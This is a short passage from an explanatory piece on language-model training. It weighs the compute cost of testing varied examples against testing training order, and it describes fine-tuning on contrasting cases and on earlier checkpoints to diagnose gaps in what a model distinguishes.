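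Testing varied examples also takes much less computing than testing the order of training. Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and comparing several orders would require a full run for each. A developer who suspects that a model lacks a distinction can fine-tune it on a few million tokens of contrasting cases and then test it on situations of a different kind. If the model still fails, fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint on the same cases would help to show whether they came too late or were too few.
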